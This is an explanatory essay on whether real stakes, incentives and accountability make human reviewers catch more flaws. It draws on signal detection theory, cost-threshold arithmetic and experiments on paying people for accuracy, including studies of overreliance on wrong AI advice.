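# Stakes, accountability and incentives in laboratory and real-world approval decisions

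## The objection that reviewers in studies have nothing to lose

In an approval decision, someone accepts or rejects what another person or a system has proposed. Examples include a bank officer granting a loan, a judge signing a search warrant, and a software developer accepting code that a program wrote. Institutions assign these decisions to human reviewers because they assume the reviewers will notice bad proposals.

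Laboratory studies give some reason to doubt this objection. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. Participants readily found the agent's mistake when it made an automated check fail, but they often missed it when it passed the checks, and were often highly confident all the same. Following wrong advice, which psychologists call overreliance, also occurs well outside programming. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), access to an AI with mostly wrong answers cut people's accuracy on film questions to about a third.

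When participants in paid studies miss flaws, a common objection is that they have little to lose. They give up an hour or less, collect a small fee, and never hear of the task again. According to this objection, people who have to answer for their approvals would look harder. Would they also miss fewer flaws?

The objection is worth taking seriously, partly because researchers in the field partly concede it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on people deciding with AI help, counts 11 studies, about half of those it examined, that acknowledge the limits of recruiting laypeople for tasks unrelated to their expertise or to anything they have at stake. The 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when a task mattered little or time was short. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies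 the objection to a well-known experiment with management consultants. Consultants given an AI model and a task just beyond its competence worked faster than colleagues without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The published data don't show whether they trusted the model too much or judged its reliability accurately but checked little because they had little at stake.

### Four things that "real stakes" can mean

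"Real stakes" can refer to several features of a decision, such as a city official's approval of a building plan. One is the size of the possible harm, since a floor may collapse if she passes a plan with an undersized beam. Another is who bears that harm, which would be the people under the floor and not the official, unless the plan were for her own house. A third is her pay, which may not depend on the beam at all. If the city gives a bonus for clearing the backlog, it rewards her for approving. A fourth is accountability, because she may have to explain at an inquiry why she signed.

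*Stakes* are the size of a decision's consequences for the reviewer or anyone else. An *incentive* is a reward or penalty for the reviewer that depends on her decision or its outcome. *Accountability* is her expectation of having to justify the decision to someone who can reward or punish her. That person might judge her on how she reached the decision (process accountability) or on how it turned out (outcome accountability).

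Stakes, accountability and incentives often occur separately. A participant who earns ten cents for each right answer has an incentive but little stake or accountability. A volunteer who reviews changes to widely used software may be unpaid and answer to nobody in particular, even though a mistake could do enormous harm to strangers. The three can also conflict. A reviewer who expects an inquiry has reason to look harder, but she also has reason to follow a recommendation, because doing so would protect her from blame. We can't say whether "real stakes" would help without specifying which of the three would change.

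### Catching more flaws, and merely rejecting more

It is also not obvious what counts as helping. Suppose three reviewers each check the same 100 building plans, 10 of which are flawed. Approving a flawed plan is a *miss*, and rejecting a sound one is a *false alarm*.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans caught (of 10) | Misses | False alarms (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
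| Ben | 8 | 2 | 9 | 89 |
| Cleo | 8 | 2 | 30 | 68 |

Ben and Cleo each catch three more flawed plans than Ada. Ben rejects no more sound plans than Ada does, so he must be better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. Cleo rejects 21 more sound plans than Ada, so she could be no better than Ada at telling them apart and just more willing to reject plans.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on ambiguous evidence, separates a reviewer's ability to detect flaws from her willingness to reject. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that the items to detect and the items to ignore overlap in appearance, so some sound plans look worse than some flawed ones. The less the two groups overlap for a reviewer, the better her *detection ability*. Her *decision threshold* is the point at which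 she rejects a plan, which one can express as how probable a flaw must seem to her. She can change her threshold at will, but deciding to reject more plans does not by itself improve her detection ability.

The usual measure of detection ability is d′. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) sets it out, one takes the share of real targets detected, H, and the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, F, and computes

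d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Ada catches 50% of flawed plans and rejects 10% of sound ones, so her d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.3. Ben's, at 80% and 10%, is about 2.1. Cleo's, at 80% and 33%, is about 1.3 again. A study that counted only misses would give Ben and Cleo the same mark. A study that counted only correct decisions would put both Ada and Cleo below a reviewer who approved the entire pile unread, since that reviewer would be right 90 times.

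### What higher stakes can change

Cleo may still be doing the sensible thing. That depends on what each error costs. Suppose a miss costs the reviewer L, a false alarm costs her K, and correct decisions cost nothing. If she thinks a plan has probability p of being flawed, approving it carries an expected cost of p × L and rejecting it an expected cost of (1 − p) × K. Rejection is cheaper when

p > K / (K + L).

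The rule is old. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive it for computer programs that sort items into classes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace an equivalent formula in medicine, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat.

With K = 10 and L = 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, so the reviewer should reject some plans that are very probably sound. Banks do the same with card payments. Elkan (2001) observes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that refusing a large payment can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate. Cleo's policy is also justified at these values of K and L. If she works from the same impressions as Ada but has a lower threshold for rejecting, she rejects 24 plans that Ada would pass, of which 3, or 12.5%, are flawed.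 She avoids 300 in losses from misses and adds 210 from false alarms, but her policy would be a bad one if the two errors were equally harmful.

Multiplying both costs by ten gives a threshold of 100/(100 + 1,000), which is still about 9%. Elkan states the general result that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged, since this amounts to changing the unit of account. A reviewer who already weighs her errors properly therefore has no reason to decide differently about any plan, given the same evidence, when both errors become ten times as costly.

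By contrast, raising only one of the penalties changes the threshold. If the penalty for a miss rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold drops to about 1% and she rejects many more plans. If the city instead punishes delay, so that a false alarm also carries a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 50% and she approves plans she would once have rejected. Either change could greatly alter how often she misses a problem without changing her ability to detect one.

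When both costs rise together, then, higher stakes can help only by making more checking worthwhile. The formula takes the reviewer's evidence as given, and checking is how she gets more of it. Lijo offers a simple model of how much is worth getting. A reviewer looks through a draft for a flaw that would take κ minutes to find on average, if it is there. Repairing it costs R minutes, and letting it through costs c minutes later on. Checking stops paying once the draft's probability of being flawed falls below

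κ / (c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the cut-off is a flaw rate of about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the flaw rate divided by the cut-off. If one draft in ten is flawed, that is about 12 minutes. If the cost of an escaped flaw is ten times higher, the best time rises to about 24 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with a flaw drops from 0.85% to 0.08%. On these assumptions the objection is right, and the effect of higher stakes is large.

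This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, though. One is that a reviewer who looks for longer will find the flaw. For a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise it, κ might be 500 minutes, and then checking would not be worthwhile unless at least 85% of drafts were flawed. Another is that the reviewer treats all of c as her own loss. Lijo remarks that the consequences of an escaped defect fall on "someone, often someone else". If she feels only a tenth of c, 60 minutes out of 600, her cut-off rises to 10%, and with one draft in ten flawed she has no selfish reason to check. A modest penalty of her own may therefore increase a reviewer's attention more than great harm to other people. This is a prediction to test, because the model describes a reviewer who calculates, and real reviewers may care about strangers or about doing the job properly.

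### Differences that pass for an effect of stakes

Comparing professionals at work with laboratory participants does not isolate the effect of having something to lose, because the two groups also differ in many other ways.

Flaws are usually far rarer at work than in studies. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, whereas the standard laboratory search task has a target on half the trials. Rarity alone changes behaviour a great deal. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts an early experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, in which cutting targets from 50% of trials to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such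 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one. Their threshold for doing so rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to detect targets showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average may be somewhat too high, but the direction is hardly in doubt.

This matters for the objection because the rarity of flaws can cancel the effect of higher stakes. Ling and Sheng point out that making a class rarer has the same effect in the arithmetic as making it less serious to miss. If a miss is ten times as bad at work as in the laboratory, and the odds of a flaw are a tenth as high, the ideal reviewer needs the same amount of evidence to reject in both places. A clinic could produce as many misses as a laboratory, or more, even if its stakes made everyone more careful. *Graded prioritisation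 of targets in search* (2023) provides some direct evidence. In its experiment, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

The difference in expertise between laboratory and workplace reviewers may matter less than people expect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals in how much rarity shifted the threshold, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Experience also brings shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct once it passes its unit tests, which are small automated checks. Still, experts can recognise flaws that laypeople would miss, so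 a workplace that outperforms a laboratory may owe its success to training.

A reviewer with forty cases to finish in a morning has less time to check each one, whatever the stakes. Good tools make checking faster, and in Lijo's formula, halving the time it takes to find a flaw has the same effect on the cut-off as doubling c − R, the net loss from letting the flaw through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when it was easier to verify, and also when the consequences of an error became more salient. An office that introduces a personal penalty and better software in the same month will not be able to tell which of them worked.

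Many experiments also tell participants after every trial whether they were right, whereas the official may learn about the beam in ten years or never. She will almost certainly never learn that a plan she rejected was sound. Caruso and colleagues found that trial-by-trial feedback was associated with a larger shift against reporting rare targets, probably because participants were repeatedly told they were right that nothing was there. Experiments that give constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how much rarity hurts performance at work.

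### The nine cases

In an ideal test, researchers would change one of the four things at random for working reviewers and compare their decisions with a reliable record of which proposals were flawed. Few institutions would allow this, but nine cases are close enough to be informative. In each, the harm, the pay or the accountability varies or is well above the laboratory norm, and researchers could count at least some of the errors or observe how much reviewers examined a proposal before approving it.

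Three lines of evidence are mainly experimental, which makes cause and effect easier to establish but the conditions less like those of a real job. Offering students about a month's income for correct judgments tests the objection that laboratory pay is too small to matter. Paying people for accuracy while an AI gives them wrong advice tests whether an incentive reduces overreliance. Telling students and pilots that they will have to answer for their errors tests the effect of accountability, which payment alone does not create.

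Radiologists read mammograms both in the clinic, where a missed cancer can lead to a patient's death, and in studies, where a miss harms nobody. Comparing the two nearly tests the objection, although the rarity of cancer and time complicate the comparison. Tennis has an unusually good record of which calls were correct, because cameras can establish where the ball landed, and a reversed call embarrasses the official in front of a crowd. Researchers can therefore see whether public correction reduced officials' errors or only changed which ones they made.

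It is harder to establish whether a judge was right. Bail decisions can show how an algorithm's recommendation affects a judge who may have to defend a release, but nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if free. Search warrants are better suited to revealing *rubber-stamping*, approval with little or no examination, than to counting misses. Loan officers and pollution auditors are easier to study, since researchers could compare ways of paying people for the same work. Loan repayments exposed some of the loan officers' errors, and the auditors' work was checked through *back-checks*, independent repeats of a sample of reviews that show whether the first reviewer was right. Software developers who approve AI-written code and actions at work are the closest match to the reviewers the objection is about. But the effects of their stakes are hard to separate from those of their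 expertise, tools and deadlines, so their behaviour is better evidence of how approval works now than of what a heavier penalty would do.

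## Paying students a month's income for correct judgments

In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler described a common way for economists to dismiss the findings of psychologists' experiments: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." He added that this was an empirical question. A fair test needs sums that matter to the participants, which makes it expensive in a rich country. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), ran theirs in Nairobi, where they could offer students a bonus of 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $130) for a correct answer, slightly more than the median participant's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

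The participants were 1,236 students from the University of Nairobi, mostly aged 18 to 24. On two standard puzzles, 34% of their unpaid answers were correct, compared with 36% in a pool of nearly 45,000 mostly American and European participants. The students were therefore not unusually bad at this kind of problem.

### Four well-known mistakes

One of the problems, slightly reworded, goes like this. Of the 40-year-old women who attend breast screening, 1% have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. A 40-year-old has tested positive. How likely is she to have cancer?

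Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or 7.8%, have cancer. Most people give a much higher figure because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. Students earned the bonus if they came within two percentage points of the correct answer. Each student solved one such problem in percentages and another in counts, with a diagram.

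A second task tested whether students could work out what evidence would prove a claim false. A friend says that in his deck every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student must choose which to turn over to find out whether the friend is lying. The correct choice is the 8 and the brown card. Many people choose the green card, which can't expose a lie because either kind of number on its back would fit the claim. Enke and colleagues also used a version of the same puzzle set in a bar, where the student must decide which of four customers to check for under-age drinking.

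The third task used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 shillings for the ball, but the answer is 5. The fourth task tested *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students first compared a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, with a number around 20 or around 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They then estimated the quantity.

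Everyone began with two questions on one of these mistakes, for a flat fee. They then answered two questions on a different mistake for a bonus of either 130 shillings (a normal laboratory payment) or 13,000 shillings. The researchers chose the size of the bonus at random for each session, so the comparison between the two bonuses is sound. The comparison with no bonus is weaker, because the questions without a bonus always came first.

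### More time, few extra correct answers

The larger bonus made students spend 39% more time on each question than the standard bonus did, or 72 seconds on average. The standard bonus had almost no effect on time compared with no bonus. The table shows how much students' answers improved with the extra time in the tasks that had a right answer. The last column gives the top of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest improvement compatible with the data.

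| Task | Extra time at high pay | Correct at standard pay | Change at high pay (points) | Largest plausible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer (bat and ball) | 35% | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Base rates, in percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Base rates, in counts | 52% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Four cards, numbers and colours | 30% | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Four cards, drinkers in a bar | 28% | 59% | +3 | 14 |

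Only the first change is statistically significant. Anchoring hardly changed either. When the irrelevant number was 60 higher, students' estimates rose by about 29 at standard pay and 30 at high pay. Excluding the show-up fee, students earned an average of about 25% of the maximum bonus at standard pay and 26% when that maximum was a hundred times larger.

The data rule out gains of more than three or four points on the two hardest versions of the problems, but a useful gain is still possible on the easier versions. Disbelief in the bonus is unlikely to explain these results, since about two-thirds of students could later state the exact amount, and the results were much the same among them.

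Enke and colleagues can't separate the possible reasons why students stopped after an extra minute or so, with a month's income at stake and plenty of time left. Students may have found hard thinking unpleasant, believed that more of it wouldn't help, or been overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence in their answers to the card problems at 6.2 on average, although they solved the harder version only 14% of the time. The bonus hardly changed their confidence. A reviewer who is already sure that a plan is sound has little reason to keep checking it, however serious the consequences of a mistake would be for her.

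Before seeing the paid results, 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students familiar with experimental economics forecast them, with $100 for the closest set of predictions. They expected more improvement than the bonuses produced. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter with the standard bonus and by another quarter with the high one. They also overestimated the extra time participants would spend, predicting that the standard bonus would add about 25% and the high one another 40% to 60%, when the actual increases were close to zero and 39%. But they did not predict that the errors would disappear, which is what the strongest version of the objection would imply.

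### Effort needs something to work on

An older review, *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), offers an explanation. It compares thinking to production, with effort as the labour and what a person already knows how to do as the capital. Money can increase effort within the hour, but skills usually take much longer to build. A participant who lacks the method a task needs will just spend longer using the wrong one.

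The Nairobi results fit this account well. Students who took longer did only slightly better: each extra minute was associated with about one percentage point more correct answers. This is only a correlation, and slower students may differ from faster ones in other ways. The card problems provide better evidence. At standard pay, students solved 19% of the puzzles with numbers and colours and 59% of those set in a bar, which have the same logic. The familiar setting let them use knowledge they already had, and they solved 40 percentage points more of the puzzles. Increasing pay a hundredfold brought no improvement. The bar version also asked students to imagine losing their job if they failed to enforce the rule, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference, since even a real month's income didn't help.

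Camerer and Hogarth looked at 74 experiments that varied participants' pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay tended to help when the task was within people's abilities but tedious, as in memory and clerical work. In a 1992 experiment by Libby and Lipe, participants studied 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Those who earned money for each correct item recalled an average of 12.0, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the controls on a list, paying per item made little difference (16.3 against 15.8). The extra effort helped people search their memories, which they had less need to do when the items were in front of them.

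Pay did little to improve performance when a task was very easy or very hard. In one task, people repeated four-digit strings, adding 0 or 1 to each digit. Their wider pupils showed that they tried harder for more money, but they were already 88% correct. In a notoriously difficult bidding problem, playing for real money did not bring people any closer to the best bid.

In a few experiments, paying people lowered their performance. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from students' grades who had won honours, and gave some of them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those who earned ten cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63%. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many of the harmful effects they list are open to dispute. But the example is relevant to approval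 decisions because it shows that extra effort can make people override a recommendation that is more accurate than their own judgment.

The review is informal, covering the studies its authors happened to know and those in four economics journals. Many of the null results may come from experiments too small to detect an effect. But other reviews from the same period reached similar conclusions. Camerer and Hogarth report that Bonner, Young and Hastie found frequent gains from pay in detection tasks such as spotting typos, and essentially none in problem-solving. In a third review, by Jenkins and colleagues, 41 of 47 studies measured how much work people did, and the effects of pay were weak in the six that measured how well they did it.

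Higher pay also often made results less variable, even when the average stayed the same, probably because fewer people gave thoughtless answers. This could matter a good deal to an institution whose main problem is the occasional reviewer who signs without reading.

### Can very high pay make people worse?

Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues argue in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (working paper 2005, journal publication 2009) that large rewards can worsen performance. They paid 87 residents of a rural town in India to play six games that tested memory, dexterity and ingenuity. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. Average spending in rural India at the time was 495 rupees per person per month, so the largest prize was comparable to the one in Nairobi.

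The first tenfold increase made no clear difference. Players won 35% of the available money in the lowest-paid group and 37% in the middle one, but only 20% in the highest. They reached the top performance level in 26%, 22% and 6% of games respectively. A very large prize may distract people from the task, or make them think consciously about movements they normally make automatically.

These figures probably make the effect look larger than it was. Players earned nothing if they narrowly missed a target, so a small drop in skill could cost them a lot of money. In a game of recalling digits, the average score fell only from 4.9 in the lowest-paid group to 4.6 in the highest, while the share of players who reached the top level fell from 43% to 21%. Groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the results for individual games are also uncertain. Ariely and colleagues compared the highest-paid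 group's share of the prize money with that of the other two groups together, and found a statistically significant drop in three of the six games.

In a second experiment, with a task closer to checking, 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched grids of 12 numbers for the two that added up to ten, for four minutes at a time. They did this once for up to $30 and once for up to $300, and won a smaller share of the larger prize. When they only had to alternate between two keys as fast as possible, the larger prize made them do better. In a third experiment, students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams when working privately and 0.67 when standing in front of a group. The payment per anagram was the same, so the difference came from the audience or something else about working in public.

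Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, repeated the number search and added an anagram task, with 149 participants at a Danish university. They published their analysis plan in advance. Participants solved 22 problems on average, and those who earned 10 kroner per solution solved about two more than those who earned 2 kroner, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). This casts doubt on a large harmful effect of ordinary bonuses, but it doesn't show what a month's income would do, since the best-paid participant received about €63. They also found that nine earlier comparisons of high and low pay had mixed results, and they suspect that journals have published too few null results.

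In Nairobi, a prize of similar value relative to income did not measurably worsen students' judgments. The Indian players had a time limit or a fixed number of attempts, and three of their games required a steady hand, whereas the students in Nairobi could think for as long as they liked. Very high pay may therefore be riskier for reviewers who work under time pressure, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

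### What carries over to checking someone else's work

The bat-and-ball question requires students to check the answer that first comes to mind. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120. High pay helped, though about half the answers were still wrong. Enke and colleagues suggest it helped because students could disprove the tempting answer without looking at the problem in a new way. By the same reasoning, a bonus should do more to help a building official notice a missing signature than an undersized beam if she doesn't know how to calculate the load.

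More recent experiments on attention support the first half of that prediction. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* (2024), participants responded faster and missed less when they could earn a reward. In *Pupil Size Sensitivity to Listening Demand Depends on Motivational State* (2023), the prospect of a reward helped people detect short gaps in a sound when the gaps were hard to hear. *Contributions of the basolateral amygdala and nucleus accumbens* (2026) reports higher accuracy on trials with a larger incentive, whether the task was easy or demanding. Fewer misses alone might only mean that people were more willing to respond. The Nairobi questions don't have this ambiguity, because students could not earn more by rejecting more readily.

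The Nairobi results could understate how much stakes help reviewers at work. The students could not get more information, so extra effort could only mean more thought. The official can ask for the engineer's calculations or visit the site, and may then find a flaw that she could not have found by thinking about the plan. She also has years to learn. Camerer and Hogarth caution that short experiments hold skill fixed, while people who face new incentives in ordinary life can take classes, practise or seek advice.

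Other differences could make higher stakes less useful at work. The students in Nairobi had no proposed answer to accept, and nobody would have blamed them for a wrong one. A reviewer can save effort by following a recommendation, and may also protect herself from blame. The students could also only win money, whereas a reviewer may mainly fear a loss. Camerer and Hogarth could not say whether gains and losses have different effects, because university ethics committees strongly object to experiments that impose losses on participants.

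## Raising the stakes for people who receive wrong AI advice

Higher stakes might help a reviewer more than they helped the students in Nairobi, because a reviewer starts with someone else's answer and may only need a reason not to agree too soon. Four sets of experiments varied how people were paid for accuracy while an AI gave them advice that was sometimes, or nearly always, wrong.

### A deadly disease and a larger bonus

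Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, invented a medical task that people without training could learn in one sitting. Participants recruited online looked at X-rays of "Blockies", imaginary animals made of blocks, and decided whether each had a bone disease. An animal was sick if it had at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine or outstretched arms. A real image-recognition model gave a recommendation for each X-ray. The model was right about 90% of the time on ordinary pictures but made more mistakes on animals in unusual postures. Johnson chose such animals, so the model was wrong on 12 of the 40 X-rays.

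Johnson randomly assigned participants to two groups. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and easily treated, and could earn a bonus of up to £1.50 on top of a £5 fee. The higher-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that the treatment would severely distress an animal that didn't need it. They could earn a bonus of up to £4.50, and saw on-screen reminders of the consequences and the bonus while they worked.

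The accuracy needed for a bonus also differed. The low-stakes group earned the full amount at 75% correct and part of it above 60%. The higher-stakes group needed more than 90% for the full amount and at least 75% for any of it. A participant who always agreed with the AI would be right on 28 of the 40 X-rays, or 70%. If the partial bonus rose evenly between 60% and 75%, she would earn about £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the higher-stakes group. To earn anything in the higher-stakes group, she would have to overrule the AI correctly at least two or three times without rejecting any correct advice. Participants could learn during practice that the AI was unreliable, because they saw the true diagnoses and the AI was wrong on 6 of the 20 practice X-rays.

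Participants diagnosed all 40 X-rays alone, then again in a different order with the AI's recommendations. The two groups took about equally long when working alone. Both were faster with the AI, but the higher-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer than the low-stakes group.

Despite the extra time, the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The higher-stakes group followed the wrong recommendations more often (an effect size of r = 0.27, which Johnson calls medium). Johnson had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. In both groups, people did worse on the 12 X-rays the AI got wrong than they had done on the same X-rays without the AI.

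This result is weak evidence by itself. Only 52 participants remained in the analysis, so an effect of r = 0.27 is barely significant. Johnson also reports the difference in time as significant, but a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 normally wouldn't be. Exclusions may also have skewed the comparison. Johnson recruited 60 people and dropped eight, seven of them for finishing in under 20 minutes. If the groups began at equal size, six of the eight came from the low-stakes group, and removing hasty people mainly from one group makes the rest of that group look more careful.

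Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear because the story, the size of the bonus, the accuracy needed and the reminders all changed together. Participants may not have felt much difference in stakes either, since both groups gave the same high median rating to the importance of an accurate diagnosis. The higher-stakes group may have become more willing to agree with the AI, or worse at telling good advice from bad. Greater willingness to agree should also have made them accept more correct advice. Johnson found no significant difference in how often the groups did so, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed one.

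The bonus may also have been a weaker incentive than it looks. If we again assume that the partial bonus rose evenly, each extra correct answer was worth 25p to a low-stakes participant between 24 and 30 correct, and 75p to a higher-stakes participant between 30 and 36. A higher-stakes participant who expected to get about 26 right had little reason to work harder on any one X-ray, because one more correct answer would still earn her no bonus.

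### Checking as a matter of costs and benefits

A larger study found that higher pay did reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often follow wrong advice because checking it, or working out their own answer, takes more effort than being right is worth to them. Accepting the AI's answer takes almost no effort but risks an error. If they are right, overreliance should fall when checking becomes easier or when a correct answer pays more.

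Their experiments used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so a participant who followed the line could be certain the suggestion was wrong.

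When the AI gave only suggestions, people followed wrong ones more often in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where working out the exit alone was hardest. Written directions ("left, left, up") were harder to check against the maze, and people who received them followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who received no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue wherever it continued beyond a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

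In another experiment, people chose between more help and more pay, which gave an estimate of how much they valued an easier check. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions. This supports the idea that people weigh effort against reward, although 100 credits were worth only ten cents.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 participants the largest mazes and paid them one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. People followed wrong suggestions less often at the higher rate, a reduction of 0.93 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). Highlighting the path, which made the AI's errors easier to see, had a larger effect, reducing overreliance by 2.47 on the same scale (interval 1.72 to 3.36).

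This study is better evidence about incentives than Johnson's, because only the pay changed and each participant experienced both rates. But judging by the design, each person saw only about four wrong suggestions, two at each pay rate. The analysis also counts only the wrong suggestions people accepted, so it can't show whether they got better at spotting wrong suggestions or became less willing to accept suggestions in general.

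### Why the two results may differ

The simplest explanation is chance, because Johnson tested so few people. But the experiments also differed in ways that matter under the cost-benefit account. The maze experiment paid for every correct answer, regardless of how the participant did on the others. Johnson paid participants for reaching a total, so a single decision might not affect their pay.

The answers also differed in how easy they were to check. Anyone who traces a path through a maze will see whether it crosses a wall. A participant looking at a Blocky had to judge whether its spine was bent enough to count as a symptom, and looking longer might not settle the matter. A bigger reward can then lead people to spend more time without giving better answers, as mostly happened in Nairobi. People who look again and remain unsure may well fall back on the recommendation, perhaps more readily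 if they have just been reminded that a mistake could kill the patient. Johnson did not test whether they do, so this is a guess about how extra time and extra overreliance could occur together.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to high-stakes work, where people may respond differently to a possible loss.

### Why paying for accuracy can reward agreement

Most experiments pay for a correct final answer, whoever found it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can make following the AI the best choice even for someone who is more accurate than the AI. Suppose a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. The AI is right with probability P(AI), and the person, if she makes the effort, with probability P(H). Accepting the AI's answer gives the higher expected payoff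 when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

The last term lowers the accuracy she should require of the AI, because accepting its answer saves her effort. If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one loses nothing and avoiding the effort of thinking is worth 1p to her, the reduction is 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on her own should then accept the answers of an AI that is right only 64% of the time. At 60p per correct answer, the reduction is less than two points, and she should accept the AI's answers only if it is right at least 79% of the time.

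The formula supports the objection that people in cheap experiments have too little at stake, since a larger γ + β makes the discount smaller. But higher stakes can only shrink the discount towards zero, where the person simply follows whichever is more accurate, her own judgment or the AI's. If the AI is right more often than she is and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she should follow it however much is at stake, and she will therefore repeat its mistakes.

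Holstein and colleagues propose a different remedy, a bonus, θ, for a correct answer that the person worked out herself. The discount disappears when θ = λ / P(H), which in the example is 1.25p. In practice an employer would have to estimate how much effort a decision takes and how accurate each worker is, both of which are hard to observe.

They tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's label and its level of confidence. They could accept the label or solve the problem themselves by picking one of 16 categories on the next screen. One group earned 6p for any correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus a fixed 3p bonus if they had solved the problem themselves. A third also earned 3p, plus a targeted 6p bonus for solving it themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was below 50%.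 The most anyone could earn was £1.80 in every group, so the groups differed in what was rewarded but not in the total at stake.

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label. Holstein and colleagues reported acceptance rates of 50.5% with ordinary pay, 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. These averages give extra weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted, and the fixed-bonus figure is lower than the rate for any of the three kinds of photograph. Averaging the rates for the three kinds instead gives about 48%, 21% and 33%, which is still a large drop with either bonus.

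| Kind of photograph | Accepted AI's label: ordinary / fixed / targeted | Correct: ordinary / fixed / targeted |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI about equally good | 49% / 18% / 32% | 61% / 60% / 60% |
| AI better | 73% / 30% / 52% | 81% / 84% / 87% |
| People better | 22% / 15% / 13% | 50% / 48% / 57% |

The middle row covers photographs that most people had found hard to identify unaided. Participants on the fixed bonus accepted the AI's label for only 30% of these photographs but still got 84% right, probably because many pressed the button to solve the problem themselves and then entered the label they had just seen.

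Some participants openly said they did this to collect the bonus. Holstein and colleagues found answers that matched the AI's label after a choice to solve independently at a rate of 45.4% with the fixed bonus, against 17.3% with ordinary pay. Not every match is a trick, since someone who correctly identifies a photograph on their own will agree with an AI that is also right, and people on the fixed bonus chose to solve far more photographs. But the accuracy on the hard photographs is difficult to explain without the trick.

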